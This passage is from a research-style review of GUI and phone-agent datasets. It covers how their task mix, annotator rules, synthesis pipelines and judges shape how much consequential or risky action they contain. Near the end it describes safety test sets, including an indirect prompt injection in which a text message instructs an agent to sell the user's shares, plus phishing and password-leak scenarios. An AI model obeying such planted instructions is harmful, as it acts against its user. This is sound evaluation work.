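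Deng and colleagues give comments and appointments, not purchases, as examples of state-changing actions. They hardly needed a separate rule about purchases, since workers who may not enter sensitive data can't use a real card, and purchases presumably end at the checkout or earlier. *GUIOdyssey* describes shopping tasks as including a purchase, but it is unclear how anyone could have paid from a temporary account. The description may cover shopping in general, with the recordings ending sooner.

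The researchers document all of these rules, but it is an inference that the rules explain why annotators working for Zhang and colleagues found so few consequential traces in AndroidControl and MoTIF. Zhang and colleagues also used test accounts, yet most of their usable traces had at least moderate impact, so test accounts alone can't explain the low figures. The request for everyday or navigational tasks probably matters more, and the privacy rules probably then removed some of the serious actions that annotators might otherwise have recorded.

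### Who the annotators are

MoTIF's 34 annotators lived in the United States and had a median age of 23.5. All but two had at least a bachelor's degree. Burns and colleagues chose people whose freelance profiles listed data entry as a skill, and required those who demonstrated tasks to have used Android before, so that unfamiliarity wouldn't add noise. Mind2Web's workers needed at least 1,000 approved assignments and an approval rate above 98%. Deng and colleagues warn that these workers may be unusually good at using the web, and that the dataset's websites are mostly English-language sites popular in the United States.

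These requirements exclude people who find apps difficult, who could be among those who gain most from an agent. The requirements could also affect which risks appear, since a group of recent graduates might rarely think of managing a pension or ordering a repeat prescription for a parent. Neither project compared age groups, so there is no direct evidence of this.

A small pool of annotators is a problem even if they are typical. If one of AndroidControl's 20 annotators always uses the search bar where other people browse menus, that habit could appear in several hundred traces. The in-domain test will contain the habit too, so an agent that has learned it will score well. For questions about how people differ, the relevant sample size is closer to the 20 annotators than to the 15,283 traces.

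Researchers often write the tasks for test sets themselves. Six computer science graduate students, all co-authors, wrote the 910 tasks in *VisualWebArena* (2024) and were encouraged to be creative. Ten co-authors wrote the tasks for *WebChoreArena*. They tried early ideas on an agent based on Claude to find its limitations and avoid tasks that were too simple. Testing ideas this way is reasonable for making a hard test, but it selects tasks partly by how difficult they were for one model. An agent's success rate on these tasks doesn't estimate its success rate on chores people would actually give it.

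### Recording people's own phone use

Logs of real use avoid many of these problems because nobody assigns the tasks. The phone logs behind *Act2Intention* record successive intentions, so they can contain sequences such as finding a restaurant and then booking a ride to it. The real part of the dataset has 13,149 intentions and 134,542 actions from 90 people, recorded between 1 March and 29 April 2024.

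Consent still affects what gets recorded. Participants knew that the study was about inferring their intentions, had been told about the privacy risks, and switched the recorder on and off themselves. Averaged over the 60 days, the data contain about 2.4 intentions per person per day. Most people open apps far more often than that, so the recorder was probably off for most of their phone use, unless many participants took part only briefly or the manufacturer discarded a large share of the records. Participants might naturally switch it off before opening a banking app. Those in *FingerTip 20K* similarly chose which of their tasks to upload.

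The recorder could also change users' behaviour, because it prompted them to state their intention every time they switched apps. Someone switching between a chat with a seller and a payment app would have to answer several times, and might put off the errand until the recording was over. The method also splits such an errand into separate intentions, although the user has only one goal.

The manufacturer screened out private details and rewrote each answer as a concise task, so even these records lack participants' original wording. That wording would be only a partial guide to how people instruct agents, because participants were explaining themselves to a recorder rather than asking for help.

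Redaction probably affects consequential actions more than others, since they tend to involve names, amounts and addresses. If a filter deletes the whole record, the action is lost. If it only masks the text, the record may show a payment of an unknown amount to an unknown person, and nobody could rate its impact with confidence.

Because of confidentiality, Yan and colleagues also had no access to the participants' ages, genders or technical backgrounds, or to details of recruitment and pay. They caution that the behaviour may reflect particular groups of users, and without this information nobody can reweight the data to resemble a wider population.

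Yan and colleagues enlarged the dataset by simulation, so 82% of its 72,511 intentions are generated. Ten people rated the realism of 30 intentions from each subset on a five-point scale, without knowing where the intentions came from. Real intentions averaged 4.19, those generated from profiles of real users 3.91, and those generated from invented profiles 3.55. Yan and colleagues call this a limited sanity check. Rating intentions individually also can't show whether the overall mix is distorted, because a thousand searches for coffee mugs could each look realistic in a dataset with no bank transfers.

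Simulation is unlikely to restore what the participants and the manufacturer left out. A language model wrote the profiles of real users from the redacted logs, then invented more profiles based on those. If people switched off the recorder before dealing with their bank, their profiles will tend to describe someone who doesn't use a bank. Yan and colleagues take all their test cases from the real subset, which keeps the generated intentions out of the scores, but that subset has the same gaps.

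## How do models generate traces, and what does each step select for?

Models can generate traces without some of the limits on human data. Generating them doesn't put an annotator's bank details at risk, and in an emulator or a privately hosted copy of a shop, an agent can place an order without anyone paying for it. But for most generated traces, a model proposes a task, an agent attempts it and a judge checks the attempt, and tasks drop out along the way. Consequential tasks probably drop out more often than harmless ones, because many of them lie deep in an app and are harder to finish and verify.

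### Proposing, attempting and checking

In the simplest design, a model starts by proposing tasks. Sun and colleagues built such a pipeline as a comparison for OS-Genesis. They gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o an app's opening screen and some example tasks, and asked it to propose new ones. GPT-4o then tried to carry these out while the system recorded the screens and actions. A variant fed three randomly chosen earlier tasks back into each new request.

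The opening screen of a shopping app shows products and a search bar, so a model will probably propose searching for products. The screen doesn't show what the account menu contains, so a task the model proposes for that menu may be impossible to complete. Cheng and colleagues report that instructions generated this way are often generic, underspecified or infeasible.

The losses at each stage multiply. Call the agent that attempts the tasks the executor. For each type of task, let p be its share of the proposals, e the executor's success rate, and k the share of successful attempts that the judge keeps. If the judge also rejects every failed attempt, then

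final share of type i = pᵢeᵢkᵢ / (p₁e₁k₁ + p₂e₂k₂ + … + pₙeₙkₙ)

Suppose a model proposes 90 harmless tasks and 10 consequential ones. The executor completes 60% of the harmless tasks and 20% of the consequential ones, and a perfect judge keeps exactly the successful traces. That leaves 54 harmless traces and 2 consequential ones. The consequential share falls from 10% to 3.6%, even though nobody decided to remove risky tasks.

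An executor half as good at both kinds of task would leave 1 consequential trace out of 28, which is the same 3.6%. The share depends on the ratio between the success rates, so a better executor raises it only if it improves proportionally more on the consequential tasks. Proposing more consequential tasks would also raise the share. At these success rates, the model would have to make 25% of its proposals consequential to get 10% consequential traces.

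These success rates are invented, and neither Sun and colleagues' pipeline nor SEE, a later one, rates its traces by impact level. But a threefold gap between kinds of task is realistic. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o on WebArena, a set of tasks on working websites that researchers host themselves. It completed 21.05% of the tasks on a content-management site and 6.25% of those on a forum. If a pipeline proposed equal numbers of tasks for these two sites and succeeded at the same rates, about 77% of its successful traces would come from the content-management site. The forum figure is imprecise because the percentages imply only about 32 forum tasks.

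### Exploring an app before writing tasks

OS-Genesis reverses the order to avoid tasks based on guesswork. A rule-based program first works through an app's interactive elements, and GPT-4o supplies text for fields that need it. Each action produces a triple of the screen before, the action and the screen after. GPT-4o turns each triple into a low-level instruction, such as "click the dropdown to display options". It then writes a high-level instruction for a larger goal that could include this step, such as "configure application settings". Finally, GPT-4o attempts the high-level instruction in the running app, and this attempt becomes the trace.

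Because each task starts from something the app did, fewer tasks should be impossible. The tasks are also more specific. Phone instructions from OS-Genesis average 18.01 words, compared with 9.64 from the task-first pipeline and 18.71 in the human data. Sun and colleagues also found that the instructions vary more in meaning than those from the two task-first pipelines, but this variety doesn't make them riskier.

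The tasks still depend on what the model treats as typical. A tap that opens a security page could be part of changing the password or checking which devices are logged in, and GPT-4o selects which task to write. For websites, the prompt offers three kinds of task, and only one, modifying content or settings, is meant to change anything. The other two are finding information and reaching a page.

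Exploration is also biased towards screens near the start. Suppose every screen has 14 elements and a program taps them at random. To get from a shopping app's front page to its password form, it might need to tap "Account", "Login and security" and "Change password" in a row. The chance that its first three taps do this is 1 in 14³, or 1 in 2,744, and with 25 elements per screen it falls to 1 in 15,625. Real programs get many attempts and may find other routes, but they will still collect far more triples from screens near the start.

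In *SEE*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed their explorer to reach further into an app. It scores each element on how relevant it seems to the app and whether it is in a structurally important place, such as the bottom bar, then subtracts a penalty for repeated or unproductive choices. A language model picks from the highest-scoring elements, though occasionally the system picks at random instead. They tested the explorer on DingTalk, a workplace app whose documentation lists its functions.

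| Share of core functions covered | Random exploration | Language model alone | SEE's explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 105 steps | 55 steps | 59 steps |
| 60% | Not reliably reached | 375 steps | 208 steps |
| 80% | Not reliably reached | Not reliably reached | 397 steps |

This result comes from one app, but it supports the worry about random exploration. The scoring's effect on consequential functions is less clear. In a shopping app, a product category seems more relevant to the app's purpose than a button for closing the account, so the relevance score could push the explorer back towards ordinary features. The penalty for repetition counters this by pushing the explorer away from features it has already tried.

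OpenMobile (Cheng and colleagues) also explores apps at random, in sessions of ten steps, but its model uses the results differently. OS-Genesis derives each task from one small piece of exploration, so its tasks will rarely combine functions from distant parts of an app. OpenMobile builds a memory of the whole app by merging near-identical screenshots from all sessions, recording which screens lead to which, and having a model describe the functions on each screen. When the model writes tasks for a screen, it receives that screen, up to four neighbouring screens and descriptions of 30 related functions from elsewhere in the app.

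Annotators compared 50 pairs of instructions and judged OpenMobile's more complex than OS-Genesis's in 68% of cases and less complex in 10%. But the executor has more chances to fail on a more complex task, so some of the added variety may disappear at the next stage. The memory also can't include a function that no session reached.

OpenMobile filters its proposed instructions before any agent attempts them. A model rates each one from 1 to 5 for complexity, clarity and reasonableness, and the pipeline discards any that score below 4 for clarity or reasonableness. Among similar instructions it keeps the one with the highest scores, and it limits the number of instructions per app. These are sensible ways to remove bad tasks, but they could also remove some consequential ones. A model might rate a request to delete every contact as unreasonable, although someone giving away a phone would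 want to do that.

The prompt also rules out a proposal to check the battery statistics and turn on Battery Saver "if necessary", because the condition would confuse the executor. Like AndroidControl's rule against ambiguity, this restriction gives the agent little practice at deciding whether an action is warranted.

### From instruction to trace

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the number of good traces depends on how capable the executing model is. In their tests, GPT-4o completed only 23.70% of AndroidWorld's tasks. They also had it attempt 500 tasks that people had written for AndroidControl, and the resulting traces were less effective as training data than those from OS-Genesis's own instructions. One explanation they offer is that tasks written in advance sometimes don't fit the state of the app. This mismatch could particularly affect consequential tasks, as it does when people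 record on empty accounts.

A stronger executor completes more tasks but makes fewer mistakes, so its traces contain few examples of recovery. Cheng and colleagues therefore switch between two models during a task. The weaker model, called the learner, starts. A monitor checks the learner's recent actions and the last two screenshots, and calls in the stronger expert model if the learner has gone off course. The expert then takes at least three steps before the learner resumes, and can intervene at most twice. In training, the agent imitates only the expert's steps, but the history before them still includes the learner's mistakes.

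Cheng and colleagues counted how often an agent recognised a mistake and tried to correct it, using 50 traces from each method. The expert alone averaged 0.42 of these recoveries per trace. Switching randomly between the models gave 0.64, and switching after a detected error gave 1.56. When the learner trained repeatedly on its own successful traces, with no expert taking over, the average was 0.10, presumably because attempts with serious mistakes seldom succeeded.

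Rescuing failed attempts can also change the mix of tasks. In the example above, the executor failed on 36 harmless tasks and 8 consequential ones. If an expert rescued half of the failures in each group, the final data would contain 72 harmless and 6 consequential traces, and the consequential share would rise from 3.6% to 7.7%. When both groups are rescued at the same rate, the group with the lower success rate grows proportionally more, because a larger share of its tasks failed.

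The rates may well differ, however, because no one can recover from an irreversible mistake. An expert can leave the wrong menu, but it can't easily restore a deleted file or recall a sent message. If it rescued only a quarter of the failed consequential tasks, there would be 4 such traces and their share would be 5.3%. The surviving traces would also be misleading, since almost every mistake in them would be one the agent could fix.

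SEE produces traces without an executor that can finish a whole task. Fan and colleagues argue that when an agent generates each trace step by step, the pipeline collects too many common routes and misses rare ones. Their explorer builds a graph of screens joined by the actions that lead from one to another. To produce a trace, the system samples some target screens and has a language model arrange them into an ordered list of subgoals with an overall instruction. A search algorithm then finds a path through the recorded transitions from each target to the next. The traces can be long, averaging 14.8 steps in the training set.

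This gives the designers direct control over p, since they can sample rare screens more often. In principle, they could set the share of traces that visit account settings. But the subgoals are screens, and many consequential actions don't lead to a new screen. Turning off a privacy setting, for example, only changes a switch on the current page. SEE may therefore be better at producing traces that reach the privacy page than traces that change a setting on it.

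The graph also leaves out some of an app's state. Fan and colleagues treat a shopping cart as the same screen before and after the user adds an item, to avoid filling the graph with duplicates. A composed trace could therefore join a step recorded with an empty cart to one recorded with an item in it. This would hardly matter for browsing, but at a checkout it could change what the user buys.

### Traces from tutorial videos

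*T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026) starts from screen recordings of people carrying out tasks, to get realistic human workflows without paying for demonstrations. The executor is the person in the video, who succeeds close to 100% of the time, so most losses come from converting the recording into a trace.

T2T first looks for stretches of video with a visible cursor and discards videos with too little activity. Phone recordings have no cursor, so T2T instead requires that at least half the sampled frames show a phone interface and that the transcript contain enough instructional phrases. It also rejects videos in which drawn boxes or arrows mark the correct button, because a model could learn to follow these marks instead of reading the screen.

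Next, T2T finds moments when part of the screen changes and takes clear frames from before and after each one. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, infers the action, its target and the task it belongs to. The pipeline then searches backwards for a frame in which the target is visible and the cursor is elsewhere. Finally, other models locate the target in that frame or report that it is absent.

If T2T can't find the target of a click, it removes that click from the trace and keeps only its description in the history of later steps. Xie and colleagues mention that some elements, including confirmation pop-ups, tend to vanish as soon as someone clicks them, and their backward search is meant to solve this problem. But when a presenter confirms quickly, there may be no usable frame, and the trace could lose the click that deletes a file.

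T2T also drops tasks with a single action, as Mind2Web's collectors did, so one-tap changes are missing from both datasets. The remaining 45,049 traces come from 16,974 videos and cover 5,696 apps. Their mix reflects what people choose to film. Only 8.5% of the traces come from phones, and the most common desktop programs include Visual Studio Code, Excel and the music program FL Studio.

Tutorials could still fill some gaps. People look up how to do things they rarely do, which might include changing a privacy setting or closing an account, and Settings is the most frequent app in T2T's phone traces. But a presenter is unlikely to film a real bank transfer, and may use an account made for the demonstration.

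In *See, Record, Do*, Beauchaine and Shue use tutorial videos only as a source of tasks. A model turns frames and subtitles into a list of instructions, and an agent then carries them out on a Windows computer. This produces new recordings of the agent's actions and the structure of each window, but it reintroduces agent failures, which Beauchaine and Shue warn may be frequent. Excel and PowerPoint together account for about 53% of the collection's 5,040 workflows, while the email programs Outlook and Thunderbird together account for about 2%.

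### What judges keep

OS-Genesis doesn't simply discard failed attempts. Sun and colleagues argue that even incomplete traces often contain useful exploration, and that they make up a large part of the data. GPT-4o scores each trace from 1 to 5 for how far it completes the task and how logically it proceeds. If trace i has score Rᵢ, the probability of drawing it at each step of training is

P(i) = Rᵢ / (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)

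A trace with the top score is therefore only five times as likely to appear as one with the bottom score. The scoring prompt also allows a higher score for a valuable attempt at a complex task, even if the agent doesn't finish the task.

The table applies different checks to the 90 harmless and 10 consequential attempts from the earlier example. The second row assumes a judge that is wrong about 10% of successes and 10% of failures. The third assumes one that rejects half of the consequential successes because it can't confirm them. The last row uses graded sampling, with each success scored 5 and each failure 2, so its counts are total scores.

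| Check | Harmless | Consequential | Consequential share | Failures within the consequential data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 54 | 2 | 3.6% | 0% |
| Judge wrong 10% of the time | 52.2 | 2.6 | 4.7% | 31% |
| Judge misses half of consequential successes | 54 | 1 | 1.8% | 0% |
| Graded sampling | 342 | 26 | 7.1% | 62% |

Graded sampling recovers much of the share that consequential tasks lost, but mainly by including failed attempts. If the prompt's allowance for complex tasks raised the score of failed consequential attempts from 2 to 3, consequential tasks would make up 9.0% of the data, and 71% of that would come from failures. Whether this is a problem depends on how an attempt failed. The earlier steps may still be good examples if the agent stopped one tap before deleting an account, but if it deleted the wrong account, the trace contains an action that no agent should imitate.

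The imperfect judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both kinds of task, yet failures make up 31% of the consequential traces it keeps and only about 7% of the harmless ones. This is because more consequential attempts fail, which gives the judge more failures to accept by mistake. A judge's overall accuracy can therefore hide much worse data in the category where errors matter most.

Published checks on judges don't show how large this problem is. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on a sample of traces and found a rank correlation of about 0.8 for both phones and websites, where 1 means identical rankings. GPT-4o and the humans therefore agreed fairly well on which traces were better, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how often a judge approves a failure. A judge that scored every trace one point too high would still rank them correctly.

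GPT-4o also had limited evidence. It received the executor's own description of every step, but screenshots of only the last three states. If an agent grants location access early in a ten-step task and then completes the task correctly, the last three screenshots will show nothing wrong. GPT-4o's input will include the permission only if the executor's description mentions it.

In other pipelines, the checks are even less independent. Cheng and colleagues collected traces from the expert alone to compare with their switching method, and kept those in which the expert marked the task complete. Beauchaine and Shue use the same model to write the task list and then, in a fresh conversation, to judge whether the agent carried it out. If the model misread the video, it could easily approve a trace in which the agent correctly carried out the wrong task.

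In SEE, a model checks each transition by comparing the screens before and after the action and deciding whether the result fits the action. Fan and colleagues had a separate model audit samples of the transitions. In a sample of about 500, it found 27.1% wrong without this check and 9.1% with it. In a sample of about 1,000, the figures were 29.6% and 11.1%.

The check helps, but small error rates add up over a long trace. If 9.1% of transitions are wrong and errors are independent, about 24% of 15-step traces contain no wrong transition. At an error rate of 11.1%, the share is about 17%. The true share could be higher, because errors may cluster in a few transitions that few traces use. The auditor is also a language model, and it may share some blind spots with the model it audits.

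Filtering out transitions with no visible change can also remove actions that had an effect. In *UI-Oceanus*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded 20.8 million single transitions from random exploration of mini-programs, the small apps that run inside the messaging app WeChat. Removing repeated page templates left 8.2 million. Removing transitions with no visible change left 4.3 million, and a model's check for errors and display faults left 3.4 million. The filter for visible change targets cases such as pages that are still loading, but it would also remove a tap that cancels a subscription on a server while the page stays the same.

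Stricter judges reject more traces that succeeded. A judge as strict as the one in *Act2Intention* should accept few false successes, but it probably lowers k more for account changes and payments than for setting an alarm, because screenshots often can't confirm that those changes and payments succeeded.

### Login, payment, sending and deletion

OpenMobile has the clearest restrictions. Its prompt tells the model that the device has no network connection and forbids tasks that need the internet or a login. This excludes online purchases, bank transfers, email and changes to online accounts. In the formula, p is zero for all of these tasks, so improving the executor or the judge could not add them to the data.

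The same prompt allows deletion only if the item appears in the screenshots. One of its examples of a good task is to look at the saved Bluetooth devices and delete all of them. The screenshot condition is meant to make the task possible, and the prompt doesn't distinguish items that are easy to replace from those that aren't.

Sun and colleagues say the risk of computer agents disrupting a system isn't a concern in OS-Genesis because everything runs in virtual environments. Their prompts for generating tasks don't ban payments or deletion, and one example instruction is to type a username before logging in. The sandbox gives OS-Genesis an advantage over Mind2Web's fake clicks, because an agent in a simulated shop can press "Place order" and record what happens next.

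However, the actions that Sun and colleagues list for their agents don't include asking the user anything. An agent can click, type, scroll, wait or stop, but it can't check whether the user really wants to place an order. These traces could include many actions that Zhang and colleagues' annotators would want to confirm first, and each time the agent would go ahead without confirmation.

SEE works with popular consumer apps and reaches some of their most sensitive screens. Fan and colleagues show a withdrawal process in the video app Douyin, with screens for choosing a bank card, entering identity details and typing a code from a text message. The subgoal types in their instructions include login and payment. The explorer prompts they print tell it to discover as many functions as possible and contain no rule about risky actions.

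A trace can reach such a screen without completing the action. One published instruction is to complete real-name authentication, but its last subgoal is to proceed to the screen for uploading an identity document. Another describes a hotel booking but ends at a hotel's details. If these examples are typical, a trace that counts as payment or booking by its subgoals may stop before the user has committed to anything.

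SEE also keeps interruptions that other collections tend to remove, such as permission requests, service agreements and phone calls. It records each one, and how the explorer got past it, as an ordinary transition. This makes the traces more realistic, since agents on real phones will meet the same interruptions. But Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy treats giving an app location access as an impact on the user. If the explorer usually got past permission requests by tapping "Allow", an agent trained on its traces could learn to grant permissions as a routine part of navigation.

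## How do the sources compare in risk level and domain coverage?

The pattern in Zhang and colleagues' comparison also appears in other datasets. Where the makers asked for consequential or unsafe behaviour, at least half of the cases contain it by the makers' own definitions. Most machine-synthesised collections have no risk ratings. Domain coverage is harder to compare because some makers count apps, some count categories of app or activity, and some count occupations.

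Datasets built to test safety belong in the comparison too. For *WebGuard*, annotators labelled state-changing actions on websites. For *MobileSafetyBench*, Lee, Hahm and colleagues (2024) wrote tasks for an emulated phone and had people rate how much harm each task could do. In *OS-Sentinel*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) released MobileRisk, a set of phone traces, half of which contain an unsafe step.

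| Collection | How made | Apps or sites | Domains or activities | Risky share | Who rated the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited traces | Participants looked for consequential actions | 97 apps | 21.5% browsing and searching | 73.2% of traces | Trained annotators |
| AndroidControl | People demonstrated everyday tasks | 833 apps | 40 app categories; 61.8% browsing and searching | 7.80% of sampled traces | The same annotators |
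| MoTIF | People demonstrated commands written for apps | 125 apps | 73.0% browsing and searching | 1.86% of sampled traces | The same annotators |
| T2T | Models converted tutorial videos | 5,696 apps | 8.5% of traces from phones | No figure | Nobody |
| *Act2Intention*, real subset | A recorder ran during phone use | Participants' own apps | Participants' own activities | No figure | Nobody |
| WebGuard | Annotators looked for state-changing actions | 193 sites | 22 domains | 22% of actions high-risk, 46% low-risk | Trained annotators |
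| MobileSafetyBench | Researchers wrote tasks and prepared the phone | 13 apps | Messaging, web, social media, calendar, finance | 60% of tasks high-risk | Survey respondents |
| MobileRisk | Agents attempted tasks and people corrected the traces | 50 apps and system components | Ten risk categories | 50% of traces unsafe | Students |
| Anthropic's API records | Customers' agents did their work | Customers' own tools | Nearly 50% software engineering | Mean rating per group of tool calls | Claude |

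Only the percentages in the top three rows can be compared directly, because only those rows share annotators and a scale. "Risky" has other meanings in the rest of the table. MobileRisk's annotators, for example, judged whether the agent had acted unsafely, and they accepted clearing an app's cache as safe because the user had asked for it and could undo the effect. By that standard, deleting an account at its owner's request could be safe, although Zhang and colleagues' annotators might well rate it significant. Every trace in a collection could therefore be consequential without any being unsafe.

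The units also differ. A MobileRisk trace counts as unsafe if any step is unsafe, and the most common trace length is seven steps, so when 50% of traces are unsafe, only about 7% of steps could be.

### Four ways to count coverage

The number of apps indicates how many different screen designs an agent may encounter, which matters for finding the right button, but it is a poor guide to what people do in those apps. AndroidControl has 833 apps, yet three-fifths of its sampled traces are browsing and searching. MobileSafetyBench has 13, but they include banking and stock trading. Sources also differ in what they count as an app. MobileRisk's 50 include Wi-Fi, notifications and the lock screen alongside Gmail and Amazon, and only 27 are ordinary third-party apps.

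Grouping products by purpose stops ten weather apps from looking like ten domains, but a single category can include actions with very different risks. Finance, for example, includes both checking an exchange rate and sending someone money. The number of categories also doesn't show how unevenly the data are spread across them. Two of WebGuard's seven top-level domains, social and entertainment, contribute 1,669 of its 4,939 actions. Sites in those two domains average about 43 actions each, while the 15 low-traffic sites that WebGuard sets aside for a separate test average fewer than ten.

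Lists of activities, such as account management or messaging, reflect risk more closely because they describe what happens. But the result depends on how finely researchers divide the list, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

Coverage of occupations can be measured against an external list with employment statistics. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 130 tasks for 35 occupations in 10 occupational groups. The US classification it uses has 23 major groups, so JobBench covers 43% of them. But it covers under 5% of the 743 occupations that *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) identifies as involving computer use. Neither percentage measures how well the tasks represent the apps on someone's phone.

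JobBench also illustrates why covering many occupations needn't bring more risk. Its designers used a survey of more than 1,500 workers to choose duties that workers would like an AI agent to take over. This probably excludes many actions that people would insist on doing themselves. The agents also work on documents and produce files in a temporary folder, so a mistake is unlikely to send a payment or delete a customer's account.

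### Forty-three benchmarks and the US labour market

In the largest study of coverage, Wang and colleagues compared agent benchmarks with US employment in March 2026. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. Each benchmark had to place the agent in an interactive environment and include at least some tasks that correspond to real work. The 43 include Mind2Web, VisualWebArena and WebChoreArena, but not AndroidControl or any of the purpose-built risk sets in the table above.

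The researchers took their list of work from O*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 23 job families, such as legal work or business and financial operations, and lists the tasks people do in each. They also used the database's work activities to build a list of skills, with four broad groups at the top and 41 specific skills at the bottom, such as "getting information" and "working with computers".

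OpenAI's GPT-5 then read each task's instruction together with the lists, and picked every domain and skill that applied. Wang and colleagues define the coverage of a set of tasks E on a list T as

coverage(E, T) = distinct categories matched by at least one task in E / all categories in T

Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the skills. The formula doesn't specify how finely to divide the list, but every published domain percentage is a multiple of 1/23, so 56.5% apparently means 13 of the 23 job families. The skills total matches 35 of 41, but the skill figures for three individual benchmarks match multiples of 1/9, so they may come from a coarser level of the list. The table converts some of the published percentages back into counts.

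| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional work) | 220 | 11 of 23 | 24 of 41 |
| ColBench (machine-synthesised) | 20,020 | 10 of 23 | 20 of 41 |
| SPA-Bench (smartphones) | 340 | 8 of 23 | 12 of 41 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 1,015 | 7 of 23 | 13 of 41 |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 2,294 | 3 of 23 | 7 of 41 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 12,251 | 2 of 23 | 5 of 41 |
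| All 43 | 72,342 | 13 of 23 | 35 of 41 |

Among these sources, the number of tasks has little to do with domain coverage. WebShop has more than 50 times as many tasks as GDPval but covers two job families instead of eleven. ColBench, which is machine-synthesised, has high total coverage, yet Wang and colleagues use it as an example of synthetic tasks that each involve few domains and skills. A model can apparently write tasks about many kinds of work without any single task including the range of work in a real working day.

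A benchmark counts as covering a category if it has a single matching task. One with 299 programming tasks and one contract task covers two job families, the same as one with 150 of each. One bookkeeping task covers all of business and financial operations, including budget analysts. In their account of JobBench, Li and colleagues compare two tasks for reporters. GDPval's task is to edit a story from a prepared packet of sources, while JobBench's is to check water-quality records across several years and assemble the evidence. Either task would count as covering reporters, although an agent could do well on one and badly on the other.

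### Where the benchmark tasks are concentrated

Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks are overwhelmingly concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. They had a model label each occupation's tasks as digital or physical to check whether the neglected domains were simply ones where a computer agent could do little.

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
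|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Management is the most striking gap because it is highly digital and well paid. Benchmarks also focus heavily on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Few benchmark tasks involve interacting with other people. This matters for risk because actions that affect others are among those that worried Zhang and colleagues' experts. However, Wang and colleagues didn't rate the risk of any task.

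The study attributes the imbalance to benchmark designers' preference for tasks they can easily specify and verify. This is consistent with how model judges and automatic checks remove ambiguous requests and hard-to-confirm outcomes from other datasets. The explanation remains an interpretation, because the study compares distributions and doesn't test why designers chose their tasks.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers weighted the benchmarks. To reduce cost, they sampled each large benchmark in batches of five tasks until coverage almost stopped growing, which cut the total from 72,342 tasks to 10,288. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) hold 68% of the original tasks but only 14% of the sample. The percentages are therefore close to an average across benchmarks, and they could change if every task were counted or if each benchmark were weighted by how often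 developers run it.

Most examples (77.1%) also belong to several domains. The shares in the table are percentages of 19,179 examples, nearly twice the number of sampled tasks, so they apparently count each match between a task and a domain. If so, management has about 270 matches and legal work has fewer than 60.

### How reliable is the mapping?

GPT-5 found a valid domain for 91.2% of the examples and a valid skill for 95.5%. Two people reviewed 90 randomly selected examples to check the matches. Agreement between the reviewers and the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills.

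That level of agreement is high enough to trust the main finding, since errors in a tenth of the matches could hardly create such a large concentration in programming. It is weaker evidence about the rare domains. If the 90 examples reflected the overall mix, they would include about two management tasks and, more likely than not, no legal ones, so the overall agreement could be just as high even if the model had matched most of the legal tasks incorrectly.

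Mapping errors also affect coverage more than shares. One mistaken match is enough to make an uncovered job family look covered, and there are many chances for this among 10,288 tasks. Sampling can instead make coverage look too low. The researchers read only 300 of WorkArena's 16,833 tasks, and a random sample of that size has a 74% chance of missing a kind of task that makes up one in a thousand. They found that coverage stayed stable when they reshuffled the tasks, but a stable estimate can still omit rare cases. It isn't clear which error is larger.

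A more basic limitation for phone agents is that O*NET describes jobs, while people planning a holiday, messaging a relative or changing a privacy setting aren't doing paid work. The mapping may still assign some of these tasks to an occupation, perhaps because a travel agent also plans trips, and it places SPA-Bench's phone tasks in eight job families. But employment figures don't measure how often people send messages or pay bills, so the study can't show whether a phone dataset has a realistic share of either. A dataset of consumer tasks could look poor by this measure and still serve consumers well.

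### Datasets written to contain risk

Risk datasets begin with a list of dangers, and their designers then create cases to fit them. The cases depend on what the designers consider dangerous and on whether they put the danger in the action, the instruction or the contents of the device.

WebGuard rates the risk of individual actions. Annotators had up to an hour to explore each site for actions that change something, which they then rated as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Typing a review is safe because nobody else can see it yet, adding an item to a cart is low-risk, and publishing the review is high-risk. A button marked "Checkout" is safe if it only leads to the next page. In a passport application, ticking a box to acknowledge the privacy terms is safe, but pressing "Submit" is high-risk. Annotators carried out an action only if they couldn't otherwise judge its consequences, so some ratings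 are based on predicted consequences.

In WebGuard, everything on a page that annotators didn't mark counted as safe by default. The proportion of safe actions therefore depends on how many ordinary links the researchers chose to keep, which is another reason not to read WebGuard's 22% as a rate for the web. The counts for its three labels add up to 4,956, which is 17 more than the stated total of 4,939, but this barely affects the percentages.

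Much of the risk in MobileSafetyBench depends on the state of the phone. Two of its tasks give the same instruction, to find an image in the Photos app and share it by Bluetooth, but the image is harmless in one task and contains credit card details in the other. Anyone who rated only the instruction, or only the tap on "Share", would give both tasks the same label.

Lee and colleagues surveyed commonly used apps, brainstormed such situations, and used a language model to add details such as names and message histories. Survey respondents then rated the potential harm, which gave 100 low-risk tasks (negligible or minor harm) and 100 high-risk tasks (moderate to severe harm). Another 50 high-risk tasks contain an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in something the agent reads. For example, the user asks the agent to check a text message, and the message contains an instruction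 to sell the user's shares. The 60% high-risk share in the comparison table includes these 50 tasks; without them, the share is 50%.

For desktop computers, *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a test set in which every instruction is harmless. The danger comes either from the surroundings, such as a link to a phishing site, or from carrying out the task, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords. OS-BLIND uses the definition of harm from OS-Harm, an earlier desktop safety test by Kuntz and colleagues, in which an action is harmful if it breaks typical acceptable-use policies or compromises system security, privacy or data integrity. Under this definition, as in MobileRisk, a consequential action that the user wants and understands may be acceptable.

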